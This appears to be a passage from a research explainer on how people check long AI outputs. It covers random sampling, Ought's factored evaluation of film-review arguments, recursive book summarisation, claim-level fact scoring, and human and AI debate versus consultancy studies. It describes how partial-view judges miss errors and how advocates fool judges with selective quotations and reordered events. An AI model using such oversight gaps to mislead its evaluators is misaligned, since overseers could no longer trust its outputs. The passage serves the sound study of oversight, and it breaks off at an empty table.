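The rater's score will therefore usually be within about six points of 80%. That may be too imprecise to decide whether this summary is acceptable. But if a developer samples 100 such summaries and averages the scores, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. Half of each summary would then be enough to compare two systems that differ by several points.

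An average also gives every clause equal weight. In a summary of a medical paper, an unsupported drug dose could do more harm than ten unsupported remarks about how the researchers organised their data. Sampling preserves the average score, but a doctor may need a score that gives more weight to the more harmful errors.

### Faults that survive sampling

Most of the studies' results fit a distinction between properties that are local and spread evenly through a text and properties that are not. Stilted grammar is of the first kind. A reader can recognise it in a single sentence, and a writer who produces one stilted sentence will probably produce more, so a random fragment is likely to resemble the rest of the text in its grammar. Raters can also estimate the share of unsupported clauses from a sample if it contains enough clauses and they have the source.

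Consistency depends on how separate passages relate. In the translated article, the fault lay in the relationship between three names, and no sentence contained all of them. Omissions are even harder to detect from a fragment. If the flood report never mentions that the town's main pumping station is due to close, each paragraph may still be accurate, and a rater would need the whole report and some outside knowledge to notice the gap. A rare serious fault, such as the multiplication error on page 31, fits in a single passage, but most samples will not include that passage.

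Some judgements depend on how much the reader has seen. In the *Real or Fake Text* experiments by Dugan and colleagues, people read a passage one sentence at a time and mark the point where they think machine-written text begins. A strange phrase can arouse suspicion as soon as it appears, but readers can notice a contradiction only once they have read both conflicting sentences, and only if they remember the first.

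A sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose one paragraph in a 20-paragraph report is faulty, and a rater receives five paragraphs at random. The other 15 are outside the sample, so the chance of missing the faulty one is 15/20, or 75%. With two faulty paragraphs, the chance of missing both is (15/20) × (14/19), or 55%.

| Faulty paragraphs out of 20 | Chance that five random paragraphs include none of them |
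|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 10 | 1.6% |

When a rater reads five randomly chosen paragraphs from a 20-paragraph output, a problem that affects half of the output's paragraphs will almost certainly appear in the sample. If only one paragraph is faulty, the rater would have to read 19 of the 20 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A contradiction between two particular paragraphs is even easier to miss, because the sample must include both, and the chance of that is (5/20) × (4/19), or about 5%.

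These figures are the best case, because they hold only if the rater recognises every fault on sight. If the rater recognises only 60% of them, the chance of catching a single faulty paragraph falls from 25% to 15%. The figures also depend on the sample being random. If the organiser always shows the first five paragraphs, no rater will see a fault in the sixth.

A clean sample should change a rater's opinion of a report only slightly. Suppose that 20% of a system's reports contain one faulty paragraph, the rest contain none, and a rater reads a random quarter of each report. Out of 100 reports, the 80 sound ones will always produce a clean sample, and so will 15 of the 20 faulty ones on average. Of the 95 reports that look clean, 15 are faulty, so a clean sample lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 16%.

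The same samples are more useful for estimating how often the system makes mistakes. Of 200 reports from this system, 40 would contain a faulty paragraph, and raters reading five paragraphs of each report would find about ten of those faults. Because the raters read a quarter of the paragraphs, the organiser can multiply by four and estimate that 40 reports are faulty. The standard error of this estimate is about 11 reports, which is small enough to distinguish this system from one that makes mistakes in most of its reports. The organiser still would not know which of the other 190 reports contain the remaining 30 faults.

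When the goal is only to rank systems, organisers may select material deliberately instead of sampling at random. For its 2025 campaign, WMT selected the half of its material on which the systems' translations differed most, because near-identical translations do little to show which system is better. This uses raters' time well, but the average score on the selected material may not match the average on everything the systems translated.

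More raters help only if they see different paragraphs. Four people who read the same five paragraphs still have a 75% chance of missing the fault. If each receives a separate random sample, the chance that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If the organiser divides the 20 paragraphs among them, five each, somebody is certain to read the faulty one.

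## Can people who each see one piece reach a sound verdict on the whole?

If four raters divide a 20-paragraph report between them, none of them reads the whole report, so the organiser needs a way to combine their separate answers into one verdict. In factored evaluation, different people judge the pieces separately, and a fixed rule combines their judgements. If this works, lay raters could check material that is too long or complicated for any one of them.

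### Arguments about film reviews

Ought, a research organisation, tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using film reviews of up to about 5,000 characters by the critic Roger Ebert. For each trial, a member of Ought's staff read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Ought calls these writers experts, but their advantage over the judges was having read the whole review. Their opinion of each claim served as the reference judgement.

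The writer then built a case for the claim, even if the claim was false. The case was a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second person who had read the review added quotations to rebut the steps of the argument.

Each judgement concerned a single step, and the judges did not see the review. Some judges read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming the subclaims were true. In a debate, by contrast, one judge usually sees the whole exchange.

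Ought calls this full version depth two. It also tested a depth-one version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and a depth-zero version, which was the claim alone. The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them at depth two. Each depth-two tree had about four steps, and an average of seven or eight people judged each step.

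Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the wording of the claims did not reveal the answers. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right.

### From separate estimates to one verdict

Ought first merged the judges' estimates for each step by taking a percentile. A low percentile gives the most doubtful judges more influence than an average would. In Ought's example, four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile, interpolated between the two lowest estimates, is 17.5%, while the average is 25%.

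A step passed if its merged estimate was above a chosen threshold, and the claim passed only if every step did. This weakest-step rule suited Ought, which cared most about not accepting false claims.

The first three rows of the results table use the settings that Ought selected for each depth, and the other rows use different settings at depth two. The counts in the last three rows follow from the rates that Ought reports.

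| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
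| 2 | 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the best settings at depth two, the rule accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. It judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, compared with 25 if it had rejected them all.

These settings probably make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose them after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which might seem a natural choice beforehand, precision falls to 0.60. The counts are also so small that one more false acceptance would have lowered the best precision from 0.91 to 0.83.

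Ought could not show that depth two worked better than depth one. Some depth-two judges also had more to read, with up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of quotations for depth-one judges. The experiment is therefore evidence that quotations help people judge a claim, but little evidence that dividing the argument into more steps helps.

The judges found some of the bad steps. When each step's score was the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, nine trees for false claims contained a step that scored below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought notes that using the average would have let more false claims through.

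The trees were also not a random sample of arguments, because the staff who wrote them knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that suited a two-level tree. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgements from people who said they had seen too much.

### How errors add up across steps

The weakest-step rule rejects many sound arguments even when the judges are fairly good. Suppose an argument has four sound steps and each passes 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole argument passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A ten-step argument passes 35% of the time. For a four-step argument to pass 90% of the time, each step would have to pass about 97% of the time.

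Judges' failures may not be independent. Up to 90% of sound arguments could pass if the same ones tend to confuse judges at every step, but only 60% will pass if the failures never coincide.

Extra steps also make an unsound argument less likely to pass, but they don't necessarily make the rule better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose a sound step passes 90% of the time and a faulty step 40%. An unsound argument with a single, faulty step passes 40% of the time, and adding three sound steps lowers this to 29% (0.4 × 0.9³). But adding three sound steps to a sound one-step argument lowers its chance of passing in the same proportion, from 90% to 66%. If sound and unsound arguments are equally common, about 69% of the accepted ones are sound with or without the extra steps.

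Splitting an argument improves the verdict if it makes the fault easier to see. If the faulty step passes only 10% of the time when judged alone, about 7% of the unsound four-step arguments pass, and 90% of the accepted arguments are sound.

With seven judges, the 1st percentile is very close to the lowest estimate, so one unusually doubtful person can cause a step to be rejected. Suppose each judge has a 5% chance of scoring a sound step below the threshold. A sound four-step argument then passes only if all 28 scores are acceptable, which has a probability of 0.95²⁸, or 24%. This may explain why the best threshold for the 1st percentile was as low as 23%. A higher threshold would have rejected more true claims because of a single low estimate.

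### Faults that judges could not see from one step

Ought examined the errors made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In nearly all the false claims that were accepted, judges had not noticed that part of the claim lacked evidence. One claim stated that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the political message excited the reviewer, who was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing rebuttals could not point out this gap, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

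Other false claims were supported by quotations that meant something different in context. One claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who saw only these quotations could reasonably assume the activists were teenagers. It is clear from the full review that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate.

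Ought describes this pattern with two conditional probabilities, where S is the false claim, q is the quotation and t is the full text:

P(S | q) > 0.6 and P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A person who has read only the quotation should consider the claim more likely than not, while someone who has also read the review should give it less than a 10% chance. The first person's mistake comes from not seeing the rest of the review, so a more careful judge, or ten judges, with the same quotation would make it too. A rebuttal quotation might correct them, but rebuttals were limited to 200 characters. A limit of 300 would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant details were scattered throughout the review.

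True claims failed for a related reason. A critic may imply that a film is good without ever saying so. One paragraph lists the small cruelties that a woman named Ruth suffers, including a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable, which a few short quotations cannot easily convey. Mistakes by the people who built the trees also contributed to 8 of the 12 wrongly rejected claims, so the verdict depended on their skill as well as on the judges.

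Ought suggested letting people write rebuttals in their own words, simplifying the steps, and building larger trees, but had not tested these changes. Simplifying may not always be possible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (a 2026 paper on having AI systems do safety research) argues that dividing a hard question still leaves some parts that are matters of judgement. For example, a judge may have to decide how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about another. The paper considers division useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but warns that the answers are hard to combine when the uncertainties in different parts are related.

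A simpler safeguard is to have one person read all the source material. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported statements in AI outputs, paid annotators checked claims against news articles. To keep the work manageable, each annotator saw only the nine or ten articles linked to a claim, while one of the researchers checked every claim against the full set. If a claim needed evidence from other articles, the researcher's label replaced the annotators'. This protects against missing context, but it requires the full reading that factored evaluation is supposed to avoid.

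### Summaries of summaries

Another approach is to condense the pieces until one person can read the result. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. Their software cut each book into passages of several hundred words, about 200 per book on average. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until it had one summary of the whole book.

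People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different levels. Their preferences trained a reward model. Each person judged a summary only against the text directly below it, which at the higher levels consisted of the model's earlier summaries, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting each judgement from someone who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much.

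For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

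In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and described it as a proposal of marriage. A person checking a higher-level summary against that description would have no reason to object if the summary repeated the error.

Under Ought's rule, a judge who notices a faulty step can reject the whole claim. In a chain of summaries, an error that gets past the first judge becomes part of what the next judge checks against. Summaries can also lose details that matter together. Wu and colleagues point out that small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they form a major theme of the book.

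They considered letting judges consult the original text when a summary seemed confusing or contradictory. This might have caught some errors, but it would have made the judges' task harder, and the models of the time could not take in enough text to do the same.

### The share of supported claims

A long factual answer doesn't have to receive a single pass or fail. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed scoring it by the share of its claims that a trusted source supports:

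Score = number of supported facts / total number of facts

Freelancers checked short biographies written by AI systems against Wikipedia. They first divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, by revising a language model's draft. Other freelancers then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's overall score was the average across its biographies, excluding requests it declined to answer. The division matters because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

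InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. These scores are from 2023 systems and are now of historical interest. The freelancers agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts that two of them labelled, not corrected for chance agreement. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less likely to be supported than those near the beginning. Raters who skip the end of an answer, as many did in the mouse-tracking study, would have missed the part with the highest error rate.

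The share of supported claims and the weakest-step rule treat a single error differently. Suppose the flood report contains 200 claims and the only false one is the multiplied maintenance cost on page 31. The share of supported claims would be 99.5%, even though the report's recommendation depends on that cost. The weakest-step rule would reject the report, but it would also reject a report whose only error was the year the town built its library.

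Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives every fact equal weight. It also measures precision but not recall, so an answer can score well by saying little. More recent studies address both limitations. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators read the question and the entire answer, then labelled each claim for importance as well as accuracy. Two more annotators relabelled a sample of 50 claims. All three sets of importance labels agreed on 96% of them, so people can apparently judge importance consistently, at least under detailed guidelines. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), doctors checked whether a published medical review supported the facts in an AI system's conclusion, and whether the conclusion included the facts it should have. The second check can reveal omissions only because the doctors had a list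 of expected facts.

Using the score also means assuming that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. That may be nearly true of birthplaces and dates, but it is less true of news. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators checking individual claims reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 on the test set. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could disagree about whether the same evidence justified "most".

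### Automated checking and the crowd

Labelling the facts in one biography cost Min and colleagues about $4, so they and others automated the work. Wei and colleagues' 2024 system, SAFE, uses a language model to split an answer into facts, searches Google for each one, and checks whether the short extracts in the search results support it.

Such checkers can match or beat inexpensive human labour. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) refers to an earlier method, apparently SAFE, that sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators. In the paper's own tests, AI judges with access to tools such as web search agreed with the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that people may be limited by fatigue and lack of time, and may overlook errors in confident writing. Beating tired or hurried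 annotators does not show that a checker is reliable, because the result depends on how good the annotators were and how difficult the claims were.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on harder claims, taken from long research reports written by AI systems, and asked whether the wider scientific literature supported them. SAFE was right about 55.9% of the 621 test claims. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, apparently because the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, and a search extract rarely contains all of it. The reported results imply that about 60% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have been slightly more accurate than using SAFE.

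Huang and colleagues' checker, which reads the whole report for context and examines each source in detail, reached 83.4% with the same language model. However, earlier versions of the reference labels had been revised partly in response to that checker's verdicts, which could favour it. The checker cost $1.16 per claim, while SAFE's cost was negligible.

Specialists had trouble with these claims as well. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among them. Without AI help, the researchers judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About four in five of the test claims contained planted errors, so many of the researchers' mistakes must have been failures to notice an error. They had the full report and could look up sources, so a partial view is only one reason somebody might misjudge a single claim.

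### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Claim-by-claim methods depend on dividing the text well. People seem able to divide text fairly consistently. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators who split an AI assistant's messages into claims produced similar lists, with an average overlap score (F1) of 0.86 out of 1. Language models can also divide text reasonably well. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, found faulty divisions in 11 of 120 passages that its system had split. Most of the faults were minor, and correcting them barely changed the average score.

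Even so, a claim can become unclear out of context. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an AI judge agreed on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim for 69% of claims. Claims taken from one of the systems often confused the researchers, and agreement rose to 75% without that system. *VISTA* likewise found messages that annotators could verify only by reading the earlier conversation.

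Leaving claims whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that an automated checker tended to accept complex statements when the evidence supported only part of them. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by counting a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it failed. They did not split sentences further because they expected imperfect splitting to add errors. Their approach follows the weakest-step rule, but with one checker applying it to one sentence with the whole report available.

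Dividing a claim is most useful when each part comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised automated checkers' F1 score by 0.06 when each subclaim had its own evidence, but the improvement was negligible when every subclaim came with the same general evidence. On another collection of claims, adding subclaims with no matching evidence lowered the score by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) also found that splitting numerical claims into questions made an AI checker less accurate, mainly because some of the questions concerned side issues. These experiments used language models as judges, but a lay rater given a peripheral question and the wrong document would probably have similar difficulties.

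Some falsehoods can't be detected by checking each piece separately, even when the text is divided perfectly. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model retell the events from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a misleading order. In one illustration, Mike is violent, and Amy then leaves him and goes out with John. The altered version reports the same true events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence and the blame shifts to Amy.

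They then measured how often automated judges scored a true summary above an altered one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, reached 50.45%. The same language model reached 64.23% when it read the whole summary alongside the source. A new method that checks the facts and also compares the order of events reached 65.25%.

Human judges who each saw one fact would face the same obstacle. They could label every fact correctly and the altered story would still score 100%, because only its order is false. Reading the whole summary did not solve the problem for the language model either, although it was small and newer models may do better. A language model wrote the altered stories, so they may be easier or harder to detect than a human writer's distortions.

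### Specialists who can each rule out one answer

Sometimes partial judgements cannot establish whether a particular answer is right but can still show how often a system is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers multiple-choice questions that no single specialist can answer. Suppose a patient could have one of four diseases, each in a different specialty. The organiser picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the patient has the disease in that specialist's field. A cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

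When the specialist says no, the organiser checks whether the AI system avoided the disease that the specialist ruled out. A correct system always avoids it. A wrong one has chosen one of three wrong diseases, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so it avoids the rejected disease two-thirds of the time. If q is the share of rejected options that the system avoids, its accuracy A is:

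A = 3q − 2

With four options, a system that avoids 90% of the rejected options is right about 70% of the time. With K options, its accuracy is A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of rejected options it avoids.

The estimate needs more data than ordinary marking would. At 70% accuracy with four options, Yin and colleagues' formula requires about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 questions with known answers. The formula also magnifies the specialists' errors, so errors that lower q by two percentage points lower the accuracy estimate by six. Even when the system's answer is not the disease that the specialist ruled out, it may still be wrong, because the patient may have one of the other two diseases.

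## Does it matter who chooses what the judge sees?

An accurate quotation can still mislead. In one science-fiction story, a machine carries people off in a spaceship. A judge who hasn't read the story has to decide whether the machine wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. A writer arguing for the second answer quotes the machine's warning that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive "in a damaged condition", and adds that bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. But the story never mentions bounty hunters, and elsewhere the machine explains that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers.

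The example comes from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), one of several experiments on judges who depend on what other people select. An advocate can search the whole text for the lines that best support a wrong answer.

### One advocate or two

Researchers have compared consultancy with debate. In consultancy, a judge who has not read the text questions a single advocate who has. The experimenter assigns this consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time, and doesn't tell the judge when it is wrong. In debate, two advocates who have read the text defend opposite answers, and each can quote passages that the other left out. Ought's rebuttals served a similar purpose but could only be quotations, whereas debaters can also explain in their own words what is wrong or missing.

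*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. Debate should do better if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

The main experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

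### Two studies in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers read the stories and argued for the answers they were assigned. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong one, so they had good reason to argue persuasively for wrong answers.

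The judges were 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could always open and search the story. In some trials they had nothing else, in others they also saw both sides' quotations, and in others they saw the quotations and the arguments. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments added. Judges also did best with quotations but no arguments on the remaining questions.

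The quotations helped even though half of them came from people defending a wrong answer. One reason may be that judges could click on a quotation to read the text around it in the story. When judges saw arguments, each extra quotation supporting an answer made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently and never pointed out each other's mistakes, so in the two-turn study they added a counter-argument to each side. They also hired more careful judges, the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement with the story available.

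The counter-arguments did not help either. Judges who read everything were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Paying judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure had a larger effect, reducing wrong answers to about 13% with or without arguments, although correct answers also became less common.

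Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read a sample of the arguments and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the other side. But some questions were matters of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and had a good case for either answer.

### Debates about a story the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the story. Nineteen people at New York University served as both debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to the university's debate team and six to the research team, so they were not a typical crowd. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as genuine. Consultants had twice as much space, so judges got the same amount of material per round in both arrangements.

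After each round, the judge assigned a probability to each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The score was:

Score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge continued. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who assigns 90% to the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, while one who assigns it only 5% scores below −4.

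Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. They also needed less of the story in debates, which revealed an average of 3.5% of the text in 2.7 rounds, compared with 5.8% in 4 rounds for consultancies. The average consultancy score was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

The judges' mistakes suggest why a second advocate helped. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the debater defending the correct answer can supply that evidence without being asked, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, that debater had left out important evidence. In 25% of those debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other.

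The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the project and the group of participants changed over those months. When they used GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 often repeated its quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the correct one.

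Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the story. The researchers selected the 21 human judges for their agreement with others and the quality of their explanations.

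These judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. So a consultant improved accuracy even though it was wrong half the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the finished debate. Judges were more often right when they were confident. In debates without questioning, they were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

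| Study | Access to the story | Comparison condition | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with opposed arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn (most tempting wrong answers) | 90 seconds | Both sides' quotations | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Both sides' quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | None | One advocate | 74% | 84% |
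| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates | None | One advocate | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates | None | No advocate | 60% | 88% |

### Why the later judges gained

Differences between the comparison conditions explain much of the apparent reversal. In the 2022 study, judges who saw no arguments still had quotations from both sides and could open the story. This gave them most of what an opponent can provide, including a way to see a quotation in context. In the two later studies, judges who saw no debate had one advocate or none. Neither study gave judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the 2022 results do not contradict the later ones. Evidence chosen by opposing sides may help judges a great deal, and the arguments about it may add little.

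A fairer comparison with debate is "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each side but the two do not answer each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people's existing beliefs affect their supervision of AI systems, reports that earlier researchers found this the strongest alternative to debate that they tried. If debate beats double consultancy, the improvement must come from the replies.

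The judges' access to the text probably matters too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. When the answer was in an article, judges did better with a debate than with neither the debate nor the article, but no better than when they could read the article. Debate may therefore help less when judges have another way to see the text, as they did in 2022.

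Michael's and Khan's groups also used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, which removed many of the debatable ones. Their judges had more practice too. Michael and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every debate, while Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on trial rounds. The crowd workers in 2022 typically answered in under a minute. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each one contributed. Letting judges ask questions is an unlikely explanation, since it made no difference in Khan's debates.

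Consultancy also looks worse than it might in practice because the consultant is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues report that judges believed human consultants who defended the wrong answer 40% of the time. For overall accuracy to be 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer. If judges behaved in the same way with a consultant who was right in 90% of cases, their accuracy would be:

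0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%

That is about the same as the 84% for debate. But judges would still accept 40% of the consultant's wrong answers, and those are the cases for which a developer needs a judge. Kenton and colleagues examined this by letting AI consultants choose which answer to defend. The AI judges found the consultants equally convincing whether their choice was right or wrong. In debates, the judges accepted wrong choices much less often, but they also rejected slightly more correct ones.

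Debate's advantage over consultancy grows with the advocates' skill, because skilled consultants are better at hiding evidence and skilled opponents in a debate are better at finding it. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with human advocates, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, although neither change was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges, which became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive and less accurate as consultants did. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters improved accuracy, but by a smaller amount.

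### Claims that judges already have views about

Many people already have opinions about COVID-19 before they judge a claim about it, which is rarely true of an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about the disease, such as that homemade masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. The 68 participants were recruited through Prolific, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. They judged each claim true or false, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advocates that could cite reference sources, and then judged it again.

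| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Their claim that debate benefited mainstream judges most is based on comparing debate with consultancy, which made those judges less accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap for sceptics was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

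A consultant, arguing alone, did the most damage when it argued against a judge who had started out right. Only 49.3% of these judges, and 39.5% of the mainstream ones, still had the correct answer at the end. A consultant who wrongly agreed with a judge did less harm, because the judge was already wrong, but only 18.9% of those judges corrected themselves. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

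The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. The lead was about 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably smaller for climate change. Neither comparison shows how well judges would have done with the same sources but no advocates.

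A more recent trial suggests that debate can help people judge specialised material too, although many still judge it wrongly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to assess. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. The paper also says the benefit transferred to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value for that increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of an effect.

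### When a few fact checks make verdicts worse

An informal experiment in 2026 found that letting judges check some facts for themselves can backfire, at least when the judges are AI models. The experimenter wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds with an AI model's help and prepared 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, debated each question three times. Both could see the relevant description. The judge saw only the debate but could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the same model, whether the description supported a statement. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

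The table shows how often the debater defending the wrong answer won. The larger judge was the same model as the debaters, and the smaller one was Llama 3 8B.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
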